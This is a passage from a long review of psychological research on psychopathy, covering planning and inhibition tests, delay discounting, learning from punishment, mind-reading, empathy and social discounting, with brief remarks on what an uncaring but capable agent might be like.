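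Other tests did show differences. Each extra point on the interpersonal facet, which covers charm and manipulativeness, was associated with 0.45 more points for producing words, 0.26 for explaining proverbs, 0.18 on the ordinary Stroop task and 0.15 on the switching version. Two men five points apart on the facet would therefore differ by about 2.2 points in word production, a sizable gap. The scoring may account for part of it, because raters give points for glib talk on the facet, and fast talk raises the word-production score regardless of content.

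By contrast, each extra point on the antisocial facet was associated with scores 0.12 to 0.14 points lower on both Stroop tasks and the proverbs test. The expected difference between a man with no antisocial points and one with all 10 is less than half a standard deviation.

The large study doesn't settle the matter alone. Delfin and colleagues cite earlier work with the same tower test in which prisoners with higher Factor 2 scores did worse. In their own study, they found fairly strong evidence that Swedish offenders with more lifestyle traits spent less time thinking before the first move, but only weak evidence that they solved fewer problems. The large study and the earlier work could both be right, since haste may hurt performance only on harder puzzles.

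### Inhibition on its own

Gillespie, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Psychopathy and response inhibition*, pooled 17 studies with 1,394 people, counting only go/no-go and stop-signal tasks. They found a correlation of −.143 between psychopathy and inhibition, or a *d* of about −0.29. This is somewhat larger than the −0.20 in the later meta-analysis, which also counted Stroop tasks and several others. Because the effect is so small, both groups of researchers doubt that poor inhibition is central to psychopathy.

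Most of the individual studies were too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. A typical one had about a one in five chance of finding it, and a study would need about 300 participants to have an 80% chance. The most extreme result came from a Canadian study of 60 prisoners, in which high scorers pressed the button wrongly 16.5 times on average and low scorers 3.3 times. Without the largest effect, the pooled correlation falls to −.10.

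Gillespie and colleagues found no difference between the two halves of psychopathy, which seems to contradict the 2024 meta-analysis. The correlations were −.036 for interpersonal and affective traits and −.059 for lifestyle and antisocial traits, and neither was reliable. Gillespie and colleagues took this to mean that poor inhibition goes with psychopathy as a whole. But only nine studies reported the halves separately, and their correlations were much weaker than those in the full set, so there was little effect to divide between the two halves.

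The two analyses disagree less than they first appear to. Converted to *d*, the correlation for interpersonal and affective traits is about −0.07, the same as in the 2024 analysis. The two differ on lifestyle and antisocial traits, where the figures are −0.12 and −0.23. A small deficit specific to these traits seems more likely than not, because the larger analysis has more than twice as many studies on this point and the Stroop results from the 811 prisoners also link antisocial traits to weaker inhibition.

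In the Swedish study, no facet of psychopathy was related to performance on the stop-signal task, but 53 men had no usable result because they stopped too rarely or too often for the method to work. Those who stopped too rarely may have been some of the most impulsive, so leaving them out could easily hide a link between impulsivity and difficulty stopping.

### Offenders in general

Antisocial people as a broad group do worse on these tests than people high in psychopathy. *Executive functioning in antisocial behavior* (Jansen and Franse, 2024) combined 133 studies that compared 9,318 antisocial people with 11,738 others. The antisocial groups ranged from children with conduct problems to adult prisoners, and on average they performed 0.42 standard deviations worse. The gap was 0.15 on the Tower of London, the best-known tower task, and 0.83 on the Porteus Maze.

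Jansen and Franse compared antisocial people with people who were not antisocial, while many psychopathy studies compare prisoners who score high on psychopathy with prisoners who score low. High-scoring prisoners may share whatever weaknesses prisoners have in general and differ only slightly from low-scoring ones.

Burghart and colleagues read the figure of 0.42 as the deficit in antisocial personality disorder, and argue that executive problems come with antisocial conduct more than with psychopathic personality. The figure is poor support for that argument. Only 79 of the 1,238 effects that Jansen and Franse pooled concerned the disorder. Two earlier meta-analyses, which Jansen and Franse summarize, also point the other way:

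| Meta-analysis | All antisocial groups | Antisocial personality disorder | Psychopathy | Criminality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan and Lilienfeld (2000) | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| Ogilvie and colleagues (2011) | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

In both, the deficit was smaller for the disorder than for psychopathy. De Brito, Viding and colleagues (2013) made a more direct comparison in *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, testing violent offenders with the disorder, 17 with psychopathy and 28 without. According to Delfin and colleagues, the two groups had similar deficits. With so few men, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

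Psychiatric problems may explain much of the gap between antisocial people and others. When the comparison group had the same diagnosis as the antisocial group, such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a substance use disorder or schizophrenia, the difference fell from 0.42 to 0.06. Only 11% of the studies made such a comparison. Jansen and Franse conclude that the deficits could come from the psychiatric problems and have little to do with antisocial behavior as such. For ADHD, disinhibition could also explain the smaller difference, because impulsivity is a symptom of ADHD and matching two groups on that diagnosis partly matches them on disinhibition.

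### From puzzles to life plans

These results don't show that psychopaths cannot plan. Even with a gap as large as the inflated figure of −0.50, about 31 in 100 people in the psychopathic group would plan better than the average person in the comparison group. With the −0.12 for interpersonal and affective traits, the number would be about 45 in 100, compared with 50 in 100 if there were no difference between the groups.

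The deficits that do exist tend to occur with disinhibition, so they give little reason to expect bad planning from an agent that is indifferent but not impulsive. The evidence that callous people have roughly normal executive function is stronger than the evidence that they have any advantage. Only boldness and the interpersonal traits were associated with better performance, mostly on tests of working memory or verbal skill.

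Performance on tower tasks doesn't show that psychopaths can plan, at least if planning includes the follow-through that Cleckley's patients lacked. In a tower task, the participant is given a goal, sees every piece on one screen and finishes in minutes, with an examiner close by. To finish a training course, a person has to choose the goal, keep caring about it for months and turn up on days when something else is more fun.

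More realistic tests may reveal difficulties in daily life that short puzzles miss. *Prison brain?*, a review of research on executive function in prisoners, describes a study that used a set of tests designed to resemble everyday demands, including a task to plan a route around a zoo while following a set of rules. Non-violent offenders scored between 1.0 and 1.7 standard deviations below the comparison group on several planning tasks, while other studies using tower and maze tests found no reliable differences. This was a single study, and the researchers had not selected the offenders for psychopathy.

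Following people for years would be a better test of long-range planning than any of these tasks. PCL-R scores can't replace such a study, because a lack of realistic long-term goals is one of the items scored.

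## Patience and learning from punishment

The puzzles and reaction tests in the previous section carried no rewards or penalties. In ordinary life, people stick to a plan largely because they want the result or fear what will happen if they stop. Psychologists have studied both motives in people high in psychopathy. Tests of patience offer a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later, and tests of learning from punishment measure whether people stop doing something that brings a penalty.

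### How delay reduces value

Delay discounting is the loss of a reward's value to a person as it moves further into the future. West, Psederska and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying distinct profiles of impulsivity for the four facets of psychopathy*, use a common formula for it:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay, V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person now, and k measures how impatient the person is. If k is 0.01 per day, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/1.3, or about $77 now. If k is 0.05, it is worth 100/2.5, or $40. Given a choice between $50 today and $100 in 30 days, a person with a k of 0.01 would wait for the $100 and a person with a k of 0.05 would take the $50. Researchers estimate k from many such choices. The Monetary Choice Questionnaire, a common test, has 27 of them, with delays from a week to about six months.

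Under this formula, value falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so a person's preferences can reverse as time passes. In an example from *Neurobiological bases of intertemporal choices* (Moreira, Pinto and colleagues, 2016), most people prefer $100 now to $110 in two weeks, but almost everyone prefers $110 in 38 weeks to $100 in 36 weeks. An older model, in which value falls by the same percentage every day, doesn't allow this reversal.

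The formula also implies that impatient people abandon plans sooner. Suppose someone intends to pass up the $100 and wait two more weeks for the $110. They will change their mind when the $100 is 40 days away if their k is 0.01, and when it is 120 days away if their k is 0.05. A steep discounter can therefore sincerely make a sensible plan for the distant future and then drop it, much as Cleckley's patients did. If people high in psychopathy do discount steeply, this would help explain the patients' behavior.

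### Are people high in psychopathy impatient?

Offenders in general are impatient. *Offenders Have Higher Delay-Discounting Rates Than Non-Offenders* (Arantes, Berg and colleagues, 2013) compared 63 prisoners in New Zealand with 70 people from the community. On average, the non-offenders considered $2,520 in a year as good as $1,000 now, while the offenders wanted $8,183. This gives a discount rate, k, of about 0.004 per day for non-offenders and 0.02 for offenders. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for drug and alcohol abuse. A study that compares psychopathic prisoners with people outside prison could therefore find a difference in patience that has little to do with psychopathy.

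The results for psychopathy itself conflict, and no meta-analysis seems to have pooled them. Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Value preference in forensic population*, reviewed 25 studies of discounting in offenders, but only a few measured psychopathy, mostly in small samples. One older study offered 53 prisoners cigarettes, chocolate bars, pens or Coca-Cola, with larger amounts for those willing to wait up to a week. It could have been informative, because the prisoners knew they would receive one of their choices, but the review reports its result inconsistently. In the review's table, prisoners with "primary" psychopathy (roughly, the callous and unanxious kind) chose the longest delay more often than the others, but in its text they chose shorter delays.

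West and colleagues provide the best breakdown by facet. They studied 479 adults in Bulgaria, more than half of them former substance users, with the screening version of the psychopathy checklist. Steeper discounting went with higher scores on all four facets. With seven other measures of impulsivity held constant, people whose discounting was one standard deviation steeper scored .15 standard deviations higher on the interpersonal facet, .12 on the affective, .13 on the lifestyle and .11 on the antisocial.

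Judging by the affective figure of .12, callous people may be slightly less patient than others. But West and colleagues analyzed each facet without controlling for the other three, so some of that figure may reflect the impulsive lifestyle that often accompanies callousness. *The relationship between psychopathy and financial risk and time preferences* found steeper discounting in people with two other traits, self-centered impulsivity and stress immunity. Stress immunity is close to the calm component of boldness, so bold people may not be especially patient either.

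### Value signals in prisoners' brains

The best-known study of psychopathy and discounting found no relationship between the two. For *Disrupted Prefrontal Regulation of Striatal Subjective Value Signals in Psychopathy*, Hosking, Kastman and colleagues (2017) scanned the brains of 49 men in two medium-security prisons in Wisconsin with a mobile scanner. The men, whose average PCL-R score was 23.5, chose between hypothetical sums of money during the scan. The smaller sum was $5 to $40, available immediately or within a few weeks. The larger sum was 1% to 50% more and came two to four weeks later.

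The researchers estimated how much each man valued the options from his choices, then looked for brain activity that rose and fell with that value. In men with higher psychopathy scores, value had a stronger effect on activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards. This region also had weaker connections with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which seems to help people consider future consequences. Stronger connections normally went with a weaker response to value, as if the prefrontal region were restraining the response, but this pattern disappeared as psychopathy became more severe.

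Joshua Buckholtz, the study's senior author, told the Harvard Gazette, in *When brains overvalue immediate rewards* (2017), that people high in psychopathy may overvalue immediate rewards and neglect the future. The men's choices don't support this, since psychopathy scores were not directly related to their discount rates, according to Sebalo and colleagues. A stronger response to value doesn't have to make someone impatient, because doubling the appeal of every reward, immediate or delayed, would leave his choices unchanged.

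The null result from Wisconsin is also weak evidence. If the true correlation between psychopathy and discounting were about .13, a study of 49 people would have about a one in seven chance of detecting it. The null result is therefore compatible with the small correlation in the Bulgarian sample.

Hosking and colleagues also found that men with weaker prefrontal regulation had more convictions. The convictions came before the scan, so this doesn't establish that the brain difference caused the crimes. It is also unclear which traits are responsible. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* notes that Hosking and colleagues linked their findings mainly to interpersonal and affective traits, while some other studies linked unusual reward activity to impulsive and antisocial traits.

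### Eight numbers

Passive avoidance means learning to withhold a response that has led to punishment. Blair, Mitchell and colleagues tested it in 19 men with psychopathy and 21 comparison men (*Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy*, 2004).

In their task, a number appears on a screen and the participant either presses a key or does nothing. There are eight numbers. Pressing for four of them wins 1 point, 700, 1,400 or 2,000, and pressing for the other four loses the same amounts. Doing nothing has no effect on the score. Participants aren't told which numbers are which, so they have to press to find out. Each number appears once in every block of eight trials, and there are ten blocks. The first block doesn't count toward the results because participants are seeing each number for the first time.

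Pressing for a losing number is a passive avoidance error, and failing to press for a winning number is an omission error. A participant who pressed every time would break even, because the wins and losses in each block cancel out. One who had learned all eight numbers would gain 4,101 points per block.

The men with psychopathy made more passive avoidance errors than the comparison men. The comparison men pressed less often for numbers with larger penalties, while the men with psychopathy pressed about as often for the numbers with the largest penalties as for those with the smallest. Both groups learned from reward about equally well, and both made fewer omission errors when more points were at stake. A general learning problem would have affected the winning numbers as well, so the result suggested a specific problem with learning from punishment.

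De Brito and colleagues repeated the task with their violent offenders and 21 non-offenders, and the result was much less clear. The offenders tended to make more passive avoidance errors than the non-offenders, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). Contrary to the researchers' prediction, offenders with psychopathy did no worse than those without it.

The size of the punishment made no reliable difference in any group, so De Brito and colleagues did not reproduce the contrast Blair and colleagues had found. When reward varied, offenders with psychopathy made fewer omission errors for the 1-point number than for the numbers worth 700 and 2,000 points, the opposite of what one would expect. This group had only 17 men, so the result could easily be chance. The replication gives some support to the idea that persistent offenders learn poorly from punishment,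 but none to the idea that psychopathy makes the problem worse.

In *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* (2022), Geurts, von Borries and colleagues tested how much signals of something unpleasant hold people back from acting. The signals had less effect on violent offenders with stronger psychopathic tendencies. This fits with a weak automatic reaction to threats, but it doesn't show whether the men had trouble learning what the signals meant.

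### When reward competes with punishment

People with psychopathy can learn from punishment under some conditions. In *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, Newman and Kosson (1986) gave 60 prisoners a similar task with real money. Prisoners with psychopathy made more passive avoidance errors than other prisoners in a version where they could both win and lose money, but did just as well in a version where they could only lose money and so only had to focus on avoiding punishment.

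Joseph Newman explains this by attention, arguing that people with psychopathy who are pursuing a reward fail to take in other information, including signs that they should stop. Rothemund and colleagues (2012) contrast this with Blair's theory, in which the emotional reaction to punishment is itself weak but the person should still understand what leads to what. In Newman's account, the weak emotional reaction may result from where the person's attention goes.

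Newman's group also tested whether prisoners would wait for a better reward. In one condition, they could press a button immediately for a 40% chance of winning five cents, or wait ten seconds to press another for an 80% chance. Another condition added a five-cent penalty for each press that didn't win. The button available after five seconds won five cents on 70% of presses, and the one available after ten seconds won five cents on 90%. In both conditions, the earlier button earned an average of two cents per press and the later one earned four.

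According to De Brito and colleagues, among prisoners with low anxiety, those with psychopathy waited less often than the others only in the condition with penalties. The extra wait in that condition was five seconds instead of ten, so the penalties seem to have mattered more than the waiting. The result needs some caution because Sebalo and colleagues describe the opposite difference and rate the study's quality as poor.

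If Newman is right, a person high in psychopathy could avoid a danger well when that is their only task, but overlook the same danger while pursuing another goal. That would seriously impair their ability to carry out long plans, since most involve pursuing a reward and watching for trouble at the same time.

### Changing rules and gambling

In a reversal task, participants learn which of two choices is correct, and then the rule switches without warning. De Brito and colleagues found little difference between non-offenders, offenders with psychopathy and offenders without it when the feedback was always accurate. When the feedback was accurate only 80% of the time, non-offenders averaged 4.3 errors after the switch, offenders with psychopathy 8.1 and offenders without it 10.5. Only the difference between non-offenders and offenders without psychopathy was statistically reliable. The researchers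 excluded three non-offenders who never learned the original rule, which may have made that group look better than it was.

Earlier reversal studies had conflicting results. De Brito and colleagues cite one in which offenders with psychopathy made more errors than other offenders, and another in which violent offenders had no trouble with reversals, whatever their psychopathy scores.

The Cambridge Gambling Task does not require learning. The participant sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, guesses the color of the box that hides a token, and then decides how many points to bet. The best choice is always the more common color. When the boxes were split seven to three or six to four, offenders both with and without psychopathy chose the less common color more often than non-offenders did.

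Offenders with psychopathy were not hasty, however. They took 3.6 seconds to choose, compared with 3.1 for the other offenders and 2.6 for non-offenders, and the three groups bet similar amounts. The task also measures impatience, because the possible bets appear one after another and a player can accept an early one or wait. The groups did not differ on this measure, though waiting a few seconds for a bet is a poor guide to whether someone would wait months for a reward.

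West and colleagues used the same gambling task and found that people with higher affective or antisocial scores made slightly worse choices, with coefficients of −.10 and −.09. They also gave participants the Iowa Gambling Task, which hides the odds and makes players learn from wins and losses, but left it out of the main analysis because it added little. Other research, including *Higher Trait Psychopathy Is Associated with Increased Risky Decision-Making* (2017), has also linked psychopathy to risk-taking. These studies suggest that antisocial people make somewhat poorer decisions under risk, but they don't show that callousness is the reason.

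### Byrnes's objection

A low score on these tasks may not reflect an inability. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in a comment on an online essay that used Blair's experiment to draw lessons for AI design. He complained that the essay, like many scientific papers, used "deficit" without justifying it. People with psychopathy may find losses less unpleasant than others do. They may also have cared less about winning points than about having fun in the moment. Byrnes expects that other games would favor people who find few things aversive.

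Suppose a player can repeatedly bet on a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100. Each toss is worth $25 on average, but many people would refuse because the possible loss bothers them more than the possible gain attracts them. Someone who minded losses less would play and usually come out ahead.

Byrnes's explanation fits Blair's task less easily. Pressing for a losing number earns no points, so even a person who barely minded losing would do better not to press. The explanation works only if pressing has some appeal of its own, such as relief from boredom, though a slight appeal would be enough if losing hardly hurts. This account would also fit Newman and Kosson's experiment, since even a mild dislike of losing could guide behavior when there is nothing to win.

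Direct evidence about how punishment feels is mixed. *Autonomic responsivity during passive avoidance in incarcerated psychopaths* reports that prisoners with psychopathy had lower heart rates after punishment, although the researchers had predicted higher ones. This might mean punishment bothered them less, but heart rate also changes with attention and readiness to act.

*Psychopathic individuals exhibit but do not avoid regret during counterfactual decision making* provides evidence to the contrary. People who scored high on psychopathy were at least as likely as low scorers to report feeling bad when they learned that another choice would have turned out better, but they did not use the prospect of regret to guide their next choices. If their reports were honest, they minded bad outcomes but still failed to avoid them.

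### Telling the explanations apart

A simple learning model shows why short experiments can't easily settle the question. Suppose that each loss moves a person's expectation part of the way toward how bad the loss feels. After *n* losses of size *L*, the expected loss is

ρL × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

where α is the speed of learning and ρ is the fraction of the loss that the person feels. The table compares a slow learner who feels losses fully with a fast learner who feels only 30% of them. Each loss is 1,000 points.

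| Person | Expected loss after 3 losses | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner (α = 0.1, ρ = 1) | 271 | 651 | 958 |
| Fast learner who minds less (α = 0.5, ρ = 0.3) | 262 | 300 | 300 |

After three losses, the two people expect almost the same thing and would probably make the same choices, and they differ clearly only after more experience. In Blair's task, each number appears just ten times, and participants learn about it only by pressing. *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* describes an earlier computer model that reproduced the performance of psychopathic offenders by weakening the association between numbers and punishment. That makes slow learning a plausible explanation, but a model with normal learning and a weaker response to losses might fit as well.

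A better experiment would separately measure whether people know what causes a punishment and whether they dislike it. *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* describes a task that could be adapted. Participants can make two responses, both of which earn points. One also triggers a warning signal followed by a loss, which participants can sometimes prevent with a shield. Researchers can check whether people fear the signal and, separately, whether they avoid the response that causes it. In that study, which did not select participants for psychopathy, people who were insensitive to punishment had failed to learn which action led to it.

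A related experiment on 48 rats, *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, supports a similar conclusion. The rats that kept making the punished response were as afraid of the punishment as the others, but they didn't change their behavior to avoid it.

To test Byrnes's objection, researchers could give the human task to prisoners with known scores on each facet of psychopathy, using real money and many trials. During the task, they would pay participants for correctly naming the costly response. In a separate test, they would ask how much each person would pay to cancel a loss that was certain to happen. Finally, they would tell everyone which response was costly and let them continue, first for small stakes and then for large ones. The explanations predict different results:

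| Explanation | Names the costly response | Pays to cancel a certain loss | Behavior after being told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot learn from punishment | No | As much as others | Stops |
| Minds losses less | Yes | Less than others | Often continues |
| Plays for fun | Yes | As much as others | Continues until the stakes rise |
| Knows and minds, but does not hold back | Yes | As much as others | Continues even at high stakes |

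Real participants may well fall between these rows. For example, someone who minds losses less has less reason to attend to them, and so might learn more slowly.

The difference matters because competence depends on what a person is trying to do. Someone who wants to avoid a loss but can't work out what causes it, or can't stop causing it, is incompetent by their own standards. But a person who knows about the loss and doesn't mind it isn't making a mistake, though they may be dangerous or unpleasant to deal with.

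A high k, meaning steep discounting of delayed rewards, is also a preference, and a person who has one may calculate perfectly well. Steep discounting becomes self-defeating when the person's preferences reverse and they repeatedly abandon plans that they still endorse for the future. Impatience is not necessarily fixed. In one experiment that Sebalo and colleagues describe, 40 prisoners saw someone else choose larger, delayed rewards and then chose such rewards more often themselves, with effects that lasted up to a month.

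The explanations also differ on what would happen if the supposed deficit disappeared. Someone who had been unable to learn from punishment would become better at getting what they want, while someone who had only minded losses less would start to want different things and be more affected by other people's threats.

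## Understanding others, cooperating and sharing

Responding sensibly to other people's threats, or winning their trust, requires some idea of what they think and want. Many people believe that psychopaths understand this as well as anyone does but don't care about it. If so, callousness would not impair their social understanding, and they would resemble a capable, uncaring agent at least in this respect.

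Cognitive empathy means working out what another person thinks or feels, while affective empathy means being moved by it. Cognitive empathy overlaps heavily with theory of mind. A salesman who notices that a customer is anxious to buy and raises the price has used cognitive empathy, but probably little affective empathy.

### Tests of mind-reading

*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 7,463 people, counting only tasks with right and wrong answers. In one common task, the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, participants see photographs of people's eyes and choose the word that best describes each person's state of mind. In others, they have to spot a tactless remark in a story or say what a character believes.

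People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse. The average correlation was −.126 (95% CI −.168 to −.083), or a *d* of about −0.25. Among people two standard deviations above average in psychopathy, about 40 in 100 would still do better than the average person. Other meta-analyses have found larger deficits in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (.21), depression (.28) and schizophrenia (about .50).

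Lower intelligence can't explain much of the deficit. Psychopathy correlates with IQ at −.07, so even if IQ correlated at .50 with performance on these tasks, IQ would account for a correlation of only about −.035 (−.07 × .50) between psychopathy and performance.

Psychopathy correlated at −.146 with performance on tasks about other people's thoughts and beliefs and at −.118 with performance on tasks about their feelings, a difference well within chance. These results don't support the proposal by some researchers that psychopaths have trouble with other people's feelings but not with their thoughts, which would leave them well equipped to manipulate. Song and colleagues suggest that people high in psychopathy may often manipulate others based on assumptions, without really understanding them.

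The correlation was also similar for the two halves of psychopathy, at −.130 for interpersonal and affective traits and −.112 for lifestyle and antisocial traits. The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much. As in the research on IQ, though, counting boldness in the first group of traits may hide a larger deficit in callous people.

The evidence of a deficit is weakest for the people with the most severe psychopathy. In studies from prisons, forensic settings and psychiatric institutions, the average correlation was −.107, with an interval from −.237 to +.023, which is compatible with no deficit. Most of the studies were also small, and a typical one had only about a one in five chance of detecting a correlation of the size the meta-analysis found.

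### Understanding and feeling

A much larger meta-analysis, *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022), combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. Samples high in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy. Antisocial groups scored 0.11 lower on affective empathy and 0.43 lower on cognitive empathy. So people high in psychopathy seem to have more trouble feeling for others than understanding them, while the opposite seems true of antisocial groups.

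The results for separate traits were as follows:

| Traits | Correlation with cognitive empathy | Correlation with affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Callous and unemotional traits | −.26 to −.27 | −.34 to −.46 |
| Harmful interpersonal traits | −.16 | −.25 |
| Traits close to antisocial behavior | −.03 to −.21 | −.03 to −.21 |

Boldness was unrelated to cognitive empathy (+.03). Callousness was the trait most strongly associated with low cognitive and affective empathy, so on average, callous people care less about others and also understand them somewhat less well.

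The correlation of about −.26 for callousness is twice the one Song and colleagues found for interpersonal and affective traits. Leaving out boldness probably explains some of the difference. Questionnaires may explain more, because many studies of empathy, like some of those on planning, rely on self-ratings that overlap with the trait.

Self-ratings show the division between understanding and feeling more sharply. Petrova (2026), in *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities*, describes a survey of 300 adults by the psychologists Stephanie Goodhew and Mark Edwards. Callous people reported little affective empathy and little concern for others, but no particular difficulty in understanding them once the analysis accounted for the other kinds of empathy. The only difference antisocial people reported was lower cognitive empathy. Together, the three kinds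 of empathy explained 58% of the variation in callousness and 8% of the variation in antisociality. The first figure is high partly because callousness and low empathy are nearly the same thing.

People higher in psychopathy also tend to score lower on tests of emotional intelligence, which have participants solve problems about recognizing, using, understanding and managing emotions. In *The relationship between trait psychopathy and emotional intelligence*, Megías, Gómez-Leal and colleagues pooled 13 samples with 2,401 people and found a correlation of −.21 (95% CI −.30 to −.12). The correlation was −.28 without the four studies that used the PCL-R, so the link seems weaker when a trained rater assesses psychopathy than when people describe themselves. They did not report results by factor, so it isn't clear whether callousness or impulsivity accounts for the correlation. Impulsive people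 might also do badly at managing emotions for reasons unrelated to reading others.

One recent study appears to show that callous people are better than others at judging what people think and feel. Gillespie and Abu-Akel, in *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, showed 92 healthy adults a 15-minute film about four friends having dinner and asked what the characters were thinking and feeling. People with higher meanness scores made fewer mistakes, especially fewer that came from reading too much into the characters' behavior.

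The meanness scores give reason to doubt this result. They averaged 44 out of 57 in a group made up mostly of young women from the community and a university. In a study of sharing described below, the average on the same scale was 12 in the comparison group and 41 among people chosen for being in the top 5% for psychopathy. If someone scored the scale backwards, the true average would be 13, about what one would expect, and the finding would be that meaner people are worse at reading others. Gillespie and Abu-Akel point to another community sample with fairly high scores, so an error isn't certain, but the study is weak evidence against two meta-analyses.

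The evidence fits a small average deficit in understanding others and a larger one in feeling. The popular view is therefore right about which deficit is larger, but it overstates how well psychopaths understand others. Many callous people read others well, but there is little evidence that callousness improves this ability.

### Seeing what someone else sees

People may score low on a test of mind-reading because they lack interest or because they lack ability. Lindsey Drayton and colleagues separated what people can do from what they do unprompted in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (2018), a study of 106 men in a high-security prison.

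In the task, the participant sees a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a human figure, or avatar, facing one of the walls. The screen also shows him whose view to take, his own or the avatar's, and a number. He judges whether that many dots are visible from that view.

Suppose one dot is in front of the avatar and one is behind it, so the participant sees two dots and the avatar sees one. If the question is about the participant's own view, the avatar is irrelevant and he only has to confirm that he sees two. Yet most people answer more slowly than they do when the avatar can see both dots. Psychologists call this slowdown altercentric interference. They usually interpret it to mean that people work out what the avatar sees without meaning to, and then have to set that answer aside. The opposite effect, egocentric interference, is when a person's own view slows down their answers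 about the avatar's.

The higher a man's PCL-R score, the less the avatar's view interfered with his answers about his own view. His own view interfered with his answers about the avatar's to about the same degree whatever his score. Men high in psychopathy could report the avatar's view accurately when the task required it. Arielle Baskin-Sommers, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2018) that psychopaths seem able to consider what others think, but do so only when it serves a goal.

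The result therefore suggests that taking another's perspective is optional for these men. They could do it when asked, but the other viewpoint did not interfere when they had no use for it. Most people may think about how a victim will feel whether they want to or not, which can make it harder to tell a profitable lie. Someone who doesn't have such involuntary thoughts could consider the victim only when planning what to say. In the dot task, not taking the avatar's perspective automatically is an advantage, because participants should ignore the avatar. The men with the least interference also had more assault charges, although this correlation can't establish that one caused the other.

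The main alternative explanation is that the task measures attention rather than mind-reading. An avatar facing left may draw the participant's attention to the left, as an arrow would. He then notices the dots on that side first, which slows his count of all the dots even if he never considers what the avatar sees.

Psychologists disagree about how much of the effect this explains. In *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, arrows and two-colored blocks also caused interference, but human figures caused more. Only the interference from human figures was related to how much people said they take others' perspectives. In *Patterns of multiple brain network activation in dot perspective task*, a brain imaging study of 82 healthy adults, the avatar but not the arrow engaged parts of a network associated with thinking about other minds. However, *Visual perspective taking is not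 automatic in a simplified Dot task* reports that the effect is not automatic in a simpler version of the task.

If attention is the explanation, men high in psychopathy may just be good at ignoring what is irrelevant to their task, which would fit Newman's theory. Researchers could test this by giving the same prisoners a version with arrows in place of the avatar. If they ignored the arrows as easily as the avatar, the finding would have little to do with other people.

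Another possible explanation is habit. Most people find company and approval rewarding, so they may practice thinking about others until it becomes automatic. A person who finds company and approval less rewarding would practice less, even if nothing in their brain were impaired. Perspective-taking could still be optional for them, but the cause would be what they enjoy, not how their minds process other viewpoints.

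### Imagining someone else's pain

Imagining another person's situation effectively arouses concern in most people. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) concluded that imagining another person in pain does not evoke empathy in psychopathy. They scanned the brains of 121 prisoners, 37 of whom had PCL-R scores of 30 or more. Their conclusion suggests that people high in psychopathy would not respond like anyone else if they were simply told to consider others.

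*Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* reports a similar result in 100 female students with milder traits. The women looked at pictures of injuries and imagined them happening either to themselves or to someone else. When they imagined someone else in pain, the more callous women had a weaker brain response of a kind that reflects sustained attention to things that matter to the viewer. Their response was not reduced when they imagined themselves in pain.

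Other studies have found that people with psychopathic traits can understand others' feelings without the usual emotional response. In experiments described in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, they identified others' feelings as well as comparison groups did, but their brain activity differed. In a study of 110 adults summarized in *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, psychopathic traits were associated with a weaker emotional reaction to others but not with worse perspective-taking, and the reverse was true of autistic traits.

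Brain activity is an indirect measure of concern, and some of these samples were small. Still, the results suggest that reminding callous people to consider others would not be enough to make them care. They could use what they learn about others without being moved by it, which might help them deceive people.

### What another person's gain is worth

What people will give up for others also indicates how much they care about them. Social discounting is the tendency to value another person's gain less the more socially distant that person is. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* (Nero, Dressel and colleagues, 2025) measured it online in 288 adults high in psychopathy and 427 others. Most of the high-psychopathy group had taken a triarchic questionnaire on the website of an organization that provides information about psychopathy, and all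 of them scored in the top 5% for their gender.

The participants imagined a list of 100 people, from the person closest to them at number 1 to a stranger at number 100, and named real people for seven positions on the list. For each one, they made nine choices between keeping a sum of money, from $155 down to $75, and splitting $150 evenly with that person. Someone who splits the money instead of keeping $155 gives up $80 so that the other person gets $75.

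The formula has the same form as the one for delay discounting:

v = V/(1 + kN)

Here N is the other person's position on the list, v is the amount the participant will give up for them, V is the amount before any discounting, and k measures how quickly generosity falls with distance. The average scores in the study's supplementary file, *Severity of Psychopathy in a Community-Recruited Sample*, correspond to a k of about 0.07 for the comparison group and 0.36 for the high-psychopathy group. If V is $80, people with these rates would give up the following amounts:

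| Position on the list | Comparison group | High-psychopathy group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (closest person) | $75 | $59 |
| 10 | $48 | $18 |
| 50 | $19 | $4 |
| 100 (stranger) | $11 | $2 |

Even the high-psychopathy group would give up a fair amount for the person closest to them. But they would give up little for the tenth-closest person, while the comparison group would still give up more than half of the $80.

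Across all participants, the correlation between psychopathy and social discounting was .43. It was .44 after the researchers excluded people whose questionnaire scores didn't match the group they were recruited for. Both figures are about six times as large as the correlation between psychopathy and IQ. When the analysis included all three triarchic traits, meanness predicted steeper discounting, while disinhibition and boldness made almost no difference.

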